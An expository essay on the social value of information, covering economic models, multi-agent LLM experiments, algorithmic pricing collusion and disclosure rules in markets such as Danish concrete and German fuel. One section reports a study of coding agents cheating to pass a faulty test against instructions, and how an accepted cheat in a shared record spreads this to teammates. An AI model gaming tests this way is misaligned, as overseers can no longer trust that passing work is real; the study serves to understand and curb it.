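The restaurants could reduce hoarding with information instead of a deposit. If each restaurant saw how many other tables a diner held that evening, it could refuse the extra bookings. Showing every assistant how many tables its rivals held would also make the market more transparent, but it would probably increase hoarding. An assistant that sees the others holding ten tables each has more reason to book ten itself before the tables run out.

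Free information can hurt agents in a group, because what each agent learns also changes what the others do. It cannot hurt an agent that decides alone, because that agent can always ignore it.

### Why information can hurt a group

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) compared the value of foreknowledge to one person with its value to everybody. In a version of his example, identical farmers will each harvest 200 units of corn next year if the year is good (probability 0.6) and 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn, where a claim to one unit if the year is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

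If only one farmer learns that the year will be good, that farmer can sell a now worthless claim to 80 units of bad-year corn for 40 units of today's corn. Those 40 units buy 133 more units of good-year corn, so the farmer ends up with 333 units instead of 200, at the others' expense. If every farmer learns the same thing, nobody buys the worthless claims and everyone ends up with 200 units, as they would have without the news. Either way, the group gains nothing, so whatever the farmers spend on finding out first is wasted.

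Public knowledge becomes useful when it can change production. Suppose each farmer can also invest one unit of today's corn in one of two ways. One yields 2.5 units in a good year and nothing in a bad year, and the other does the reverse. At the original prices the bad-year investment is worth more (1.25 against 0.75), so everyone chooses it. If all the farmers learn that the year will be good, they switch to the good-year investment. A farmer who learns this privately still makes the bad-year investment, which will produce nothing, because the claim to its output sells for more at the original prices.

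News can also leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people have insured one another. If one farm thrives in wet years and another in dry years, both farmers would agree in advance to share their harvests. But once a forecast shows whether the year will be wet or dry, the lucky one will refuse. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, cite Hirshleifer for this loss of insurance and add a different mechanism, which requires only that agents care what the others do.

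In their model, each of many agents chooses a number. It wants to be close to an unknown true value, such as the worth of an asset, and also close to what the others choose. With *r* as the weight on matching the others, an agent's best response is

choice = (1 − *r*) × own estimate of the true value + *r* × expected average choice of the others

Each agent sees a private signal about the true value and a public announcement, both of which contain errors. Because everyone sees the announcement, it also helps each agent predict what the others will choose. Agents therefore give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and its error pushes all of them in the same direction.

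The announcement has precision α and each private signal has precision β, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An agent that cared only about the true value would give the announcement a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, agents give it a weight of α/(α + β(1 − *r*)). If *r* is ¾ and the announcement is an eighth as precise as a private signal, an agent that cared only about the true value would give it a weight of one ninth, but in equilibrium agents give it one third. Their average squared error is then a third larger than it would be without the announcement. The group's welfare depends only on this error, because in this model whatever one agent gains by matching the others, another loses.

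The harm arises only when the announcement is imprecise. Making it more precise lowers welfare only while α is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)β, which is never more than an eighth of β. Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, points out that these conditions are special, and that an announcement as precise as the private signals gives higher welfare than no announcement at all. The model is a reason to worry about imprecise public signals among agents under strong pressure to conform, but it gives little support to secrecy in general.

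The bias reverses when agents want to differ from one another, as drivers choosing between two roads do. Morris and Shin show that such agents overreact to their private signals.

### Ten agents and ninety links

These models concern information about the world, but agents can also see each other's behaviour. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested how this affects a group of language models. Ten copies of one model played the same game for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. Each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the total in a shared pool. After the first round, the researchers added links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. Ten agents can have at most 90 links.

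Ilami and Heydari describe the expected effect with a simple model of imitation:

next action = *η* × target + *κ* × average action of the agents it observes + (1 − *η* − *κ*) × own last action

The *η* term is the pull of the group feedback towards whatever the game rewards, the *κ* term is imitation, and the last term is habit. If *η* is 0.1 and *κ* is 0.3, an agent that last chose 20 will next choose 18 if its target is 30 and it sees others averaging 10. The links determine whose actions each agent imitates, and so how fast a behaviour spreads. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the behaviour is good for the group.

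The six games were:

- **Exploration:** take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an unknown option that always yields 24.
- **Number guessing:** each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the sum should match a hidden target.
- **Stag hunt:** hare pays 12, and stag pays 20 if all ten agents hunt it but otherwise nothing.
- **Shared pool:** each agent contributes up to 20 tokens. The pool grows fivefold and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributed token returns 5 to the group but only half a token to its owner.
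- **Shared pool with a threshold:** contributions pay nothing until they reach a total of 800, after which the group receives 400 every round.
- **Crowded bar:** going pays 10 if fewer than seven agents go and −2 otherwise, while staying home pays 1.

What attracts an individual agent is broadly good for the group in the first three games, but often not in the last three. The table gives the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. For number guessing, it gives the distance from the target as a negative number.

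| Game | No links | All 90 links | Trend as links increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,823 | 2,031 | Better |
| Number guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | Better |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | No reliable trend |
| Shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 | Worse |
| Pool with threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | Worse |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 | Worse |

The totals imply that average contributions in the shared-pool game fell from about 13 of each agent's 20 tokens with no links to about 6 when everyone could see everyone. In the bar game, ten agents that stayed home every night would have earned 128, slightly more than the fully informed group.

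The trends were not smooth. With a threshold, the total fell to 3,057 at 40 links, recovered to 3,572 at 70 and dropped again at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that visibility spreads free-riding in this game but also helps agents coordinate to reach the threshold, so more visibility can either raise or lower the total.

Ilami and Heydari also checked whether agents responded to what they saw. In all six games, the agents that an agent observed affected its next move, even after accounting for the general trend in the group. Agents moved towards those they observed in five games but away from them in the bar game, so imitation cannot explain the damage in that game. Ilami and Heydari attribute it to synchronised attendance, because agents that see the same crowd avoid it together. It is also unclear whether agents imitate each other in the shared pool game. An agent that gives less after seeing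 others give little may be copying them or refusing to subsidise them, and the measured response would look the same.

These results all come from one small model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, and 12 runs per condition. The researchers also adjusted the games in pilot runs until information could affect the outcome. A perfect split between three games of one kind and three of the other would happen by chance one time in twenty. The type of game also doesn't determine the direction of the effect by itself. A population that started out generous and copied generosity could do better with more links, and only an experiment with those agents would show whether it did.

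#### Who observes whom

Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and compared four ways of arranging them. The arrangement made almost no difference in the games where interests agreed. It mattered in the other three:

| Arrangement | Shared pool | Pool with threshold | Crowded bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hubs with many links | 8,870 | 3,567 | 163 |
| Equal links for every agent | 8,761 | 3,135 | 124 |
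| Well mixed | 8,032 | 3,425 | 151 |
| Two tight clusters, loosely joined | 6,189 | 3,110 | 110 |

The two-cluster arrangement did worst each time, 13% to 33% worse than the best one. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to bad habits taking hold quickly inside each cluster, with too little information crossing between the clusters to correct them. The result is surprising if the problem is contagion, because a bottleneck between the clusters should slow the spread. In evolutionary models, clusters tend to protect cooperation because cooperators surrounded by cooperators earn more, so their strategy survives. The agents here could not see one another's payoffs and faced no such selection.

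The clusters did clearly worse than every alternative only in the shared-pool game. In the threshold game they scored 25 points below the equal arrangement, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. The four arrangements also differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which feature of the clusters made them do worse.

### A shared record of accepted work

Coding agents often work from a shared record that shows what their teammates did and whether it succeeded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see how such a record affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and invited agents to report the fault instead. Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates'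 earlier submissions, usually labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record. Part of that difference comes from the team instructions, which included a sentence saying that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When solitary agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw neither the sentence nor any earlier work. When both conditions included the sentence, one accepted cheat in the record still raised cheating from 44% to 96% with the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

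Vaid then varied what agents saw alongside the cheat. The results below are all for the main model, and their starting rates differ because they come from different experiments.

| Addition | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
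| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled as accepted in the record. The warning's placement also mattered, as a note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

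Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why it makes such a difference. The code also shows them how to cheat, which would explain why many copy it even after a rejection. If so, deleting rejected cheats from the record should help more than labelling them, but Vaid has not tested this. Even a record of only honest work can lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six teammates fail with honest work, 14% cheated, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty record.

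In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. Cheating reached somewhat fewer agents when neighbours were linked to one another (26%) than when links were random (34%). This is the opposite of what we would expect from the clusters in the shared-pool game, but the experiment was too small to settle the point.

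How long the habit lasts is also uncertain. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even when the record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

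Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. When it could see one that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the right training can apparently keep an agent from copying the cheats it sees. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and in another team's experiments an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. An operator that cannot count on every model to resist can still change the record agents see. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

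### Telling bidders what would have won

Showing agents more has the opposite effect when they do harm because they have learned too little. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two programs bidding for advertising space worth 1 to each. Bids run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a *first-price* auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a *second-price* auction it pays the loser's. If the bidders met only once, both would bid 0.95 in equilibrium under either rule.

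The programs use Q-learning and keep nothing from earlier auctions except an estimated value for each of the 19 bids. After a million second-price auctions, they bid 0.95. In first-price auctions, the average winning bid was 0.24, so each bidder earned about 0.38 per auction instead of 0.025, and the revenue of the seller of the space fell by the bidders' combined gain.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the low bids to what happens after one program tries a different bid. Suppose both bid 0.3 and one discovers that 0.4 wins every time. The other starts losing, tries other bids, and eventually also settles on 0.4. They now split the auctions again but pay more, so each earns 0.30 per auction instead of 0.35. The program that moved first still has its estimate for 0.3 from when both bid that amount, so 0.3 starts to look better and it goes back to that bid. The other lowered its estimate for 0.3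 while it was losing, but its estimate for 0.4 now falls too, so it tries other bids until at some point both bid 0.3 again. In a second-price auction, a winner's own bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and this pressure toward lower bids disappears.

The remedy is to tell bidders after each auction what the lowest winning bid would have been. A program can then calculate what each of the 19 possible bids would have earned. Against a rival that bids 0.4, a bid of 0.3 earns nothing, so the program's estimate for 0.3 falls and the drift back stops. With this feedback, bids in first-price auctions rose to nearly the competitive level. Google began giving buyers the same information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. The same correction worked for Asker and colleagues' sellers, but here the auctioneer makes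 it possible by changing what bidders see.

Two later papers cast doubt on how general the original problem is and weaken the case that first-price auctions are especially vulnerable. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the low bids depend on how the programs set their initial estimates, and that revenue recovers when bidders use different parameters or algorithms, or when more of them compete. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that the choice between first and second price hardly affects revenue with simple Q-learning, while the number of bidders matters most. These results have less bearing on feedback, which should still help wherever outdated estimates keep bids low.

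The programs must also use the feedback to correct their bids and be unable to use it to collude. These bidders have no memory of past auctions, so they cannot punish a rival for bidding more. Bidders with memory could use the same information to detect a higher bid and retaliate, and Banchio and Skrzypacz note that, in theory, better monitoring generally makes collusion easier to sustain. An auctioneer that publishes winning bids is therefore assuming that the information will do more to correct bidders' mistakes than to help them collude.

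### Hiding demand from sellers

The effects of revealing information about customers are similarly uncertain. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated two Q-learning sellers of the same product, for which demand is randomly high or low each period. Only an intermediary can see the level of demand. It tells the sellers, says nothing, or follows a rule of *upper censorship*, under which it always reports high demand truthfully but sometimes reports low demand as high.

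In theory, disclosure should help patient colluding sellers. In this market, sellers that know demand can charge 5 when it is high and 3 when it is low, instead of always charging 4, which raises their joint profit from 16 to 17 a period. Disclosure should hurt less patient sellers, because undercutting is most tempting when demand is high and they would know when that is.

The programs did the reverse. Those that gave a lot of weight to future profits earned more when the intermediary disclosed nothing, and those that gave them little weight earned more with full disclosure. The same happened with a different demand formula. When the intermediary misreported at the best rate, upper censorship raised profits more than full disclosure at every level of patience, so an intermediary could help sellers by deliberately blurring the information it gave them.

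Wang and Ye do not identify what causes the reversal. The size of the learning problem may contribute. Without signals, a program has 121 situations to learn about, one for each pair of previous prices. With signals for this period and the last, it has 484, so it visits each one less often. That might make it harder to learn to collude, but it does not explain why disclosure raises profits for impatient programs.

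They conclude that restricting information sharing could strengthen collusion, and they apply this to American proposals to limit what intermediaries may do with competitors' private data. The simulations support a narrower claim, that hiding the state of demand from patient Q-learning sellers can backfire. The intermediary revealed or hid demand, but sellers could see each other's last prices in every condition, so the simulations do not test what happens when sellers lose access to data about their rivals.

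### Information that no rule can hide

Programs can also learn about each other from their own results, and Hartline and colleagues object that a ban on such implicit exchange would prohibit learning itself. A simplified case from their proof shows why. A program has three actions, whose payoffs depend on a condition it cannot see:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 rounds | ½ | −1 | 0 |
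| Next 500 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds. The program meets a stricter standard than low regret: it must not be able to gain, in hindsight, by replacing every use of one action with another. It therefore has to play action 1 throughout the first half, which earns 250 points. In the second half it can play action 1 in at most 250 more rounds, because beyond that it would have earned more by replacing action 1 with action 3 every time. It must play action 2 in the remaining rounds, so it ends with at least 250 points. The extra points come from information in its own history, which a program needs in order to adapt when conditions change.

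In the full proof, the changing condition is another learning program. Both programs see only their own payoffs, so hiding rivals' prices would not remove the information.

The theorem shows that such games exist, but Hartline and colleagues accept that their worst case may not be typical. They also cite proofs that common learning algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in some first-price auctions and some forms of price competition. In a Nash equilibrium, as they define it, the history contains no information worth exploiting. A rule against implicit exchange might therefore do little harm in some of the markets where regulators worry most about collusion. It would still be a poor general rule, because nobody can tell in advance which programs will need to learn from one another to compete.

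Their argument leaves room for narrower rules. Hartline and colleagues favour statistical tests of how programs price in practice, and closer scrutiny of shared software vendors and of services that pool competitors' sensitive data. A regulator can find out which data a program receives, but it can hardly forbid the program to learn from its own sales.

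## Disclosure rules tried in real markets

A simple hypothesis is that when a government publishes sellers' prices, this helps if buyers use the prices to choose the cheapest seller and hurts if rival sellers use them to respond to every price cut.

Disclosure can do a lot of harm. In the earlier example, two sellers share the monopoly profit until one undercuts the other. If the cut stays secret for *n* periods, and each seller values the next period's profit at a fraction δ of today's, undercutting pays only if δ^*n* is below ½. If δ is 95%, the cut has to stay secret for at least 14 periods. If a regulator publishes every price after one period, patient sellers have no reason to undercut.

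### Danish concrete

Ready-mixed concrete stays usable for only about two hours in the lorry, so Danish builders in the early 1990s could typically choose among fewer than five plants. The plants posted list prices that seldom changed and gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged 25% to 31%. Denmark's Competition Council thought buyers knew too little to bargain well. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish them plant by plant, roughly every quarter.

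The Council released its first figures on 8 April 1994. Average prices for the two grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1% to 2% (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997, *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*). Around Aarhus, prices rose by 20% to 25% between April and July, and the largest discounts disappeared. Firms' prices there had differed from the local average by up to 30%, but ended up within about 2% to 4% of it.

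The Council published actual invoice prices. Sellers might have struggled to arrange this themselves, because a firm that wants to give secret discounts also wants to hide them from its trade association.

The main weakness of the study is that Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions outside the scheme. Construction was also recovering, and concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994. But shortages are unlikely to explain the price increase, because plants had used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994. Wages hardly moved and cement became cheaper.

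The regional differences also suggest that publication caused the price increases. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the plants in the scheme held nearly the whole market. They rose much less in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete closely, and in Copenhagen, where the scheme covered only half of the plants. The Council stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

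### Chilean petrol

In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to enter every new price on a public website within 15 minutes of changing it at the pump. The region around Santiago joined in March and the rest of the country followed in stages until July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) used this staggered start to compare stations in six cities before and after they joined. Disclosure raised margins by about 9% on average, and the estimate stayed between 8% and 11% whichever city Luco left out.

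The effect varied widely between neighbourhoods. Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas and fell by 4% in the richest. Luco also had records of where people used a smartphone app to look up prices. As searches became more common, margins first rose and then fell, and once Luco took searching into account, income no longer had a clear effect of its own. The rule thus seems to have helped sellers where few drivers compared prices and drivers where many did.

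That second finding is less certain than the average effect, because people choose whether to search partly in response to prices, and the app's records do not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals. The average effect also has a weakness. Only four months separated the first regions from the last, which left little time to compare them.

Drivers had little reason to search. Luco calculates that someone who filled a 50-litre tank every week would have saved $8 to $38 a year by using the cheapest station nearby instead of a random one. The average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013 because of the website.

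### Israeli supermarkets

Since May 2015, Israeli supermarket chains have had to post the price of every item in their stores online and keep it up to date. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, hired a survey firm to record prices in shops during the year before the rule took effect. They then compared the changes with those in four other groups of prices:

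- the same products in the chains' online shops, where prices were already visible
- other products whose shop prices the Israeli Consumer Council already collected
- the same products in drugstores, which were exempt
- the same products in small grocery shops, also exempt

Prices fell by 4% to 5% relative to these groups, mainly at the more expensive chains. The chains also began charging the same price in all their branches.

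None of the four comparisons is perfect. If small grocers cut their prices to keep up with the supermarkets, the true effect was larger than the estimate. The earlier prices came from a survey and the later ones from a comparison website, so differences in how the two recorded prices could also have affected the results. And because the survey began only after parliament had passed the law, it would have missed any earlier changes that chains made in anticipation. But four different comparisons gave similar results, so a chance difference in one of them is unlikely to be the explanation.

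The rule made it much cheaper for the media to survey prices, and discount chains quoted the surveys in their advertisements. Shoppers hardly used the comparison websites. Buyers can therefore benefit from published prices without searching for them, provided that a low-price seller gains by publicizing its prices. By contrast, a Danish concrete firm that gave confidential discounts was counting on its rivals not to find out.

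### Germany's live fuel prices

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a central database since September 2013, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Researchers disagreed at first about the effect. *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices* (Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth, 2017) used data from 27 European countries and concluded that petrol and diesel had both become more expensive. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compared German stations with French ones and found that petrol prices fell by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. Horvath (2019) studied 6,834 German stations and found that margins fell by 1 to 2 cents a litre.

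Dewenter has since revisited the question with other colleagues, weighting the comparison data to match earlier German trends. In *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) find that the database lowered German prices by 2 to 3 cents a litre, and the evidence now favours a small reduction.

It is less clear how long the fall in prices lasted. Montag and colleagues found that the effect was largest in the first five months and 1% to 2% after that, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues found that prices fell particularly in the long term. Forecourt Trader, a trade magazine, reports that Jürgen Doetsch, who manages a German firm with 100 stations, told its 2026 summit that average prices had not changed meaningfully. A fall of 1% or 2% would be hard to notice at stations that were changing their prices 20 times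 a day.

Montag and colleagues had to use 20.5 million reports from app users to reconstruct German prices from before the database existed. These users may not have reported on a typical selection of stations, so the researchers repeated the analysis with official weekly averages for Germany and the other 26 EU countries. The second analysis confirmed their findings.

#### What sellers already knew

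German sellers learned little from the database because the large oil companies already required their stations to record local rivals' prices several times a day. Drivers could learn much more from it, and a model that Montag and colleagues adapt from the economist Hal Varian shows why that matters.

Some drivers know every price and go to the cheapest station, while the rest pick a station at random. A high price earns more from the uninformed drivers and a low one wins the informed drivers. No fixed set of prices is an equilibrium, so stations vary their prices at random. If *v* is the highest margin that drivers will tolerate and φ is the share of drivers who know all the prices, the average margin they pay is

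*v* × (1 − φ)

Suppose *v* is 20 cents a litre and the database reaches a random fifth of all drivers. Some of them already knew the prices, so the effect depends on how many did not:

| Informed drivers before | Informed drivers after | Average margin before | Average margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 16 cents | 12.8 cents |
| 50% | 60% | 10 cents | 8 cents |

Margins fall by 3.2 cents in the first case and 2 cents in the second. The smaller fall in diesel prices fits this pattern, because German diesel cars cover about twice the distance of petrol cars, so their drivers already had more reason to follow prices. Prices also fell further where local radio stations began announcing the cheapest fuel. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), a later version of the study, adds that disclosure works better where there are many sellers.

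The model explains the German result but not the Chilean one. It assumes that stations compete and already know one another's prices, so it cannot show when disclosure would help them collude.

A government can also publish only some of the prices. Austria publishes prices for only the cheaper half of its petrol stations, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, a study of the limit on price increases that Germany introduced in 2026. Bernhardt and colleagues found that Austria's transparency measures raised petrol prices, even though a station has to be cheap to be listed, which should favour buyers. In France, similar rules made no notable difference.

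The German and Danish cases suggest a more precise hypothesis, that the effect of publication depends on who learns something new from it and can act on it. Danish concrete firms learned their rivals' secret discounts, while German petrol stations had already collected almost everything that was published.

### Airline fares that nobody could buy

If prices rise when firms publish information that mainly helps their rivals, withdrawing that information should lower prices. US airlines provided a test of this. At least once every weekday, they sent their fares to a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which they owned. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) describes how the airlines allegedly used the database to negotiate fares.

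An airline that wanted higher fares could file them with a first ticket date two weeks away. Passengers couldn't yet buy tickets at the new fare, but rivals could file the same increase, propose a different one or do nothing. The airline could keep postponing the date until every rival had matched the fare, or withdraw it at no cost.

Airlines could also bargain to end each other's discounts. If airline A offered a cheap fare on a route that mattered to airline B, B could file a cheap fare on one of A's profitable routes, set to expire within days. A shared footnote code linked the two fares, so A could understand that B would end its discount if A did the same. The airlines' computers sorted through thousands of such changes every day. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time and could not see the codes.

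The department sued eight airlines in December 1992, and the last of them settled in 1994, accepting limits on such signals. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

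The settlement took away the airlines' means of proposing fare increases, but they could still see one another's current fares and check whether rivals had discounted seats for sale, so price cuts were as visible as before. The initial fall in fares may also have happened because the airlines were cautious while prosecutors were watching. If so, it is weak evidence of how much the signals had helped the airlines coordinate.

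Airlines may have found a substitute as well. Air Freight News reports that Justice Department lawyers later accused them of "flashing" during the trial over JetBlue's attempt to buy Spirit Airlines. Flashing means posting a fare change and quickly cancelling it so that rivals notice.

### Electricity offers and petrol data

In Alberta's electricity market, generating companies offer power at prices they choose. Until 2017, a public report released ten minutes after each hour listed every offer from that hour, without company names. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, show that companies could often recognise particular rivals by the patterns in their offers, even without names.

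The report also had a legitimate use, because a company that can predict prices can plan better. *Wholesale Price Prediction* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2025) examines how much the offers improved such predictions. This research concerns how companies used the information while it was published, and does not establish whether electricity became cheaper after publication ended.

Withdrawing information from only one seller can backfire. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol retailers that had all received detailed, frequent data on one another's prices. After an antitrust settlement, one lost access while the others kept it, and competition weakened. A firm that cannot follow its rivals' prices closely cannot respond to them closely either, so its price becomes a commitment. Rivals can then charge more without expecting it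 to react to each change.

### Rent-setting software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in 2024, arguing that the software let competing landlords share confidential data and align their rents. The sharing mattered because American law generally treats collusion as illegal only if the firms communicate, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains. That rule would not cover separate programs that learn to keep prices high on their own.

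In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement that restricts how RealPage may use competitors' non-public data:

- The software may not use such data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only once they are at least 12 months old, and may not use active leases.
- The models may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state.

RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent reductions. Landlords can still use their own records and publicly advertised rents. The 12-month delay is much longer than the one in Denmark, where invoices about three months old were recent enough to change how firms priced.

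Several cities and states have gone further than a settlement with one company can. San Francisco banned rent-setting software in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis passed their own bans. San Francisco's law targets programs that process competitors' non-public data, so it is narrower than the outright ban Hartline and colleagues classify it as. They object that it would also exclude software that promotes competition.

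New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry and both public and non-public data. It applies when a shared pricing algorithm is part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces others into adopting the algorithm's prices.

Nobody appears to have measured yet how the settlement or the bans have affected rents. The cities and states acted at different times, so researchers could compare them much as Luco compared Chilean regions. They would have to account for new construction and for landlords who had already stopped using the software. Tenants never saw the confidential data, so they lose nothing directly when landlords can no longer use it. That makes a fall in rents more plausible here than in markets where buyers used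 the information too. But landlords also use the data to estimate demand, and in Wang and Ye's simulations, hiding demand from patient Q-learning sellers raised the sellers' profits.

### From managers to algorithms

People set the prices in most of these markets, and they sometimes took a long time to exploit the disclosed information. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices to the authorities. Byrne and de Roos, cited by Luco, found that the stations took twelve years to learn to coordinate through this system. The firms in Aarhus took only a few months, so slow learning was never a dependable safeguard, and it is even less dependable when a program checks rivals' prices all day.

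Software can already collect any price that a shop displays online, so an official database of such prices would give algorithmic sellers little new information and might still help buyers, as in Germany. But if a regulator published confidential discounts, leases or bids, sellers' software would gain information it cannot find on a public website, and it could respond much sooner than a Danish concrete firm reading a quarterly newsletter.

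Even the German evidence mostly predates pricing software. The database opened in 2013, and most of the stations that Assad and colleagues identified as adopters began using such software in 2017. Bernhardt and colleagues' data end in December 2018, when most stations had probably not yet adopted it. It is unknown whether live prices still help drivers when most sellers' programs read them too.

Buyers could also use software assistants to compare every price for them. In the German model, the average margin is 10 cents when half of drivers are informed. Assistants might raise that share to 90%, and the margin would then fall to 2 cents, but only if the sellers compete.

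The human cases are least informative about the effects of withdrawing data from programs that have learned too little. A station manager who has never cut prices still knows that a cut would attract customers, but such a program may not have learned this.

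## Changing how fast and when agents can react

Slow reactions from rivals protect a price cut, just as secrecy does. If a cut earns a petrol station an extra €50 an hour until its competitor reacts, the station may gain €1,200 against a competitor that checks prices once a day. It would gain less than €1 against software that checks every minute, so it would have little reason to cut.

Unequal speeds can also raise prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, 2023) studied five large online retailers of allergy medicines, some of which could change prices every hour and others only once a day or once a week. A slow retailer knows that faster rivals will undercut any price it sets, so it gains little from a low price and sets a higher one. The fast retailers can then charge more too. Brown and MacKay estimate that these differences in speed raise prices by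 about 5% without any collusion.

In stock markets, speed creates two other problems. Traders race to exploit prices that are a fraction of a second out of date, and automatic selling can trigger more automatic selling before anyone can intervene.

### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. The government adopted the rule after the war in Iran drove up fuel prices in March, hoping to make prices more transparent and limit short-term spikes. Austria has had a similar rule since 2011.

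The rule delays only price increases. A station can still match a rival's cut within minutes, but it cannot reverse its own cut until the next noon. This makes retaliation more expensive, because a station that starts a price war is stuck with its low price until then. But it also makes stations more hesitant to cut prices in the first place, and it solves the problem of coordinating increases. Before April, prices rose and fell seven or eight times a day, and ending a round of undercutting required one station to raise its price first and hope that others would follow. Now every station knows when the others can raise theirs.

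#### What happened to margins

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, by economists at the research institutes ZEW and DICE, measured margins at 14,681 stations for petrol and 15,034 for diesel over 28 days, 14 of them before the rule took effect. The margin is the price without taxes minus the recent wholesale price in the ports around Rotterdam. There was no control group because the rule applied to every station from the same day, so the researchers tested whether margins departed from their earlier level and trend on 1 April.

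Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on whether the calculation allowed for weekdays and holidays. The effect peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by 2.3 to 3.1 cents, but they had fluctuated so much before April that the rise could easily be due to chance.

Two other analyses also suggest that the rule raised petrol prices. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* estimates the increase at nearly 5 cents and finds no discernible effect on diesel. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) reports that average petrol prices were higher at every hour of the day in the two weeks after the change than in the two weeks before, although crude oil was about a cent cheaper. But any such estimate depends on a guess about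 what German prices would have been without the rule during a wartime supply crisis, so anything else that raised petrol margins in early April would look like an effect of the rule.

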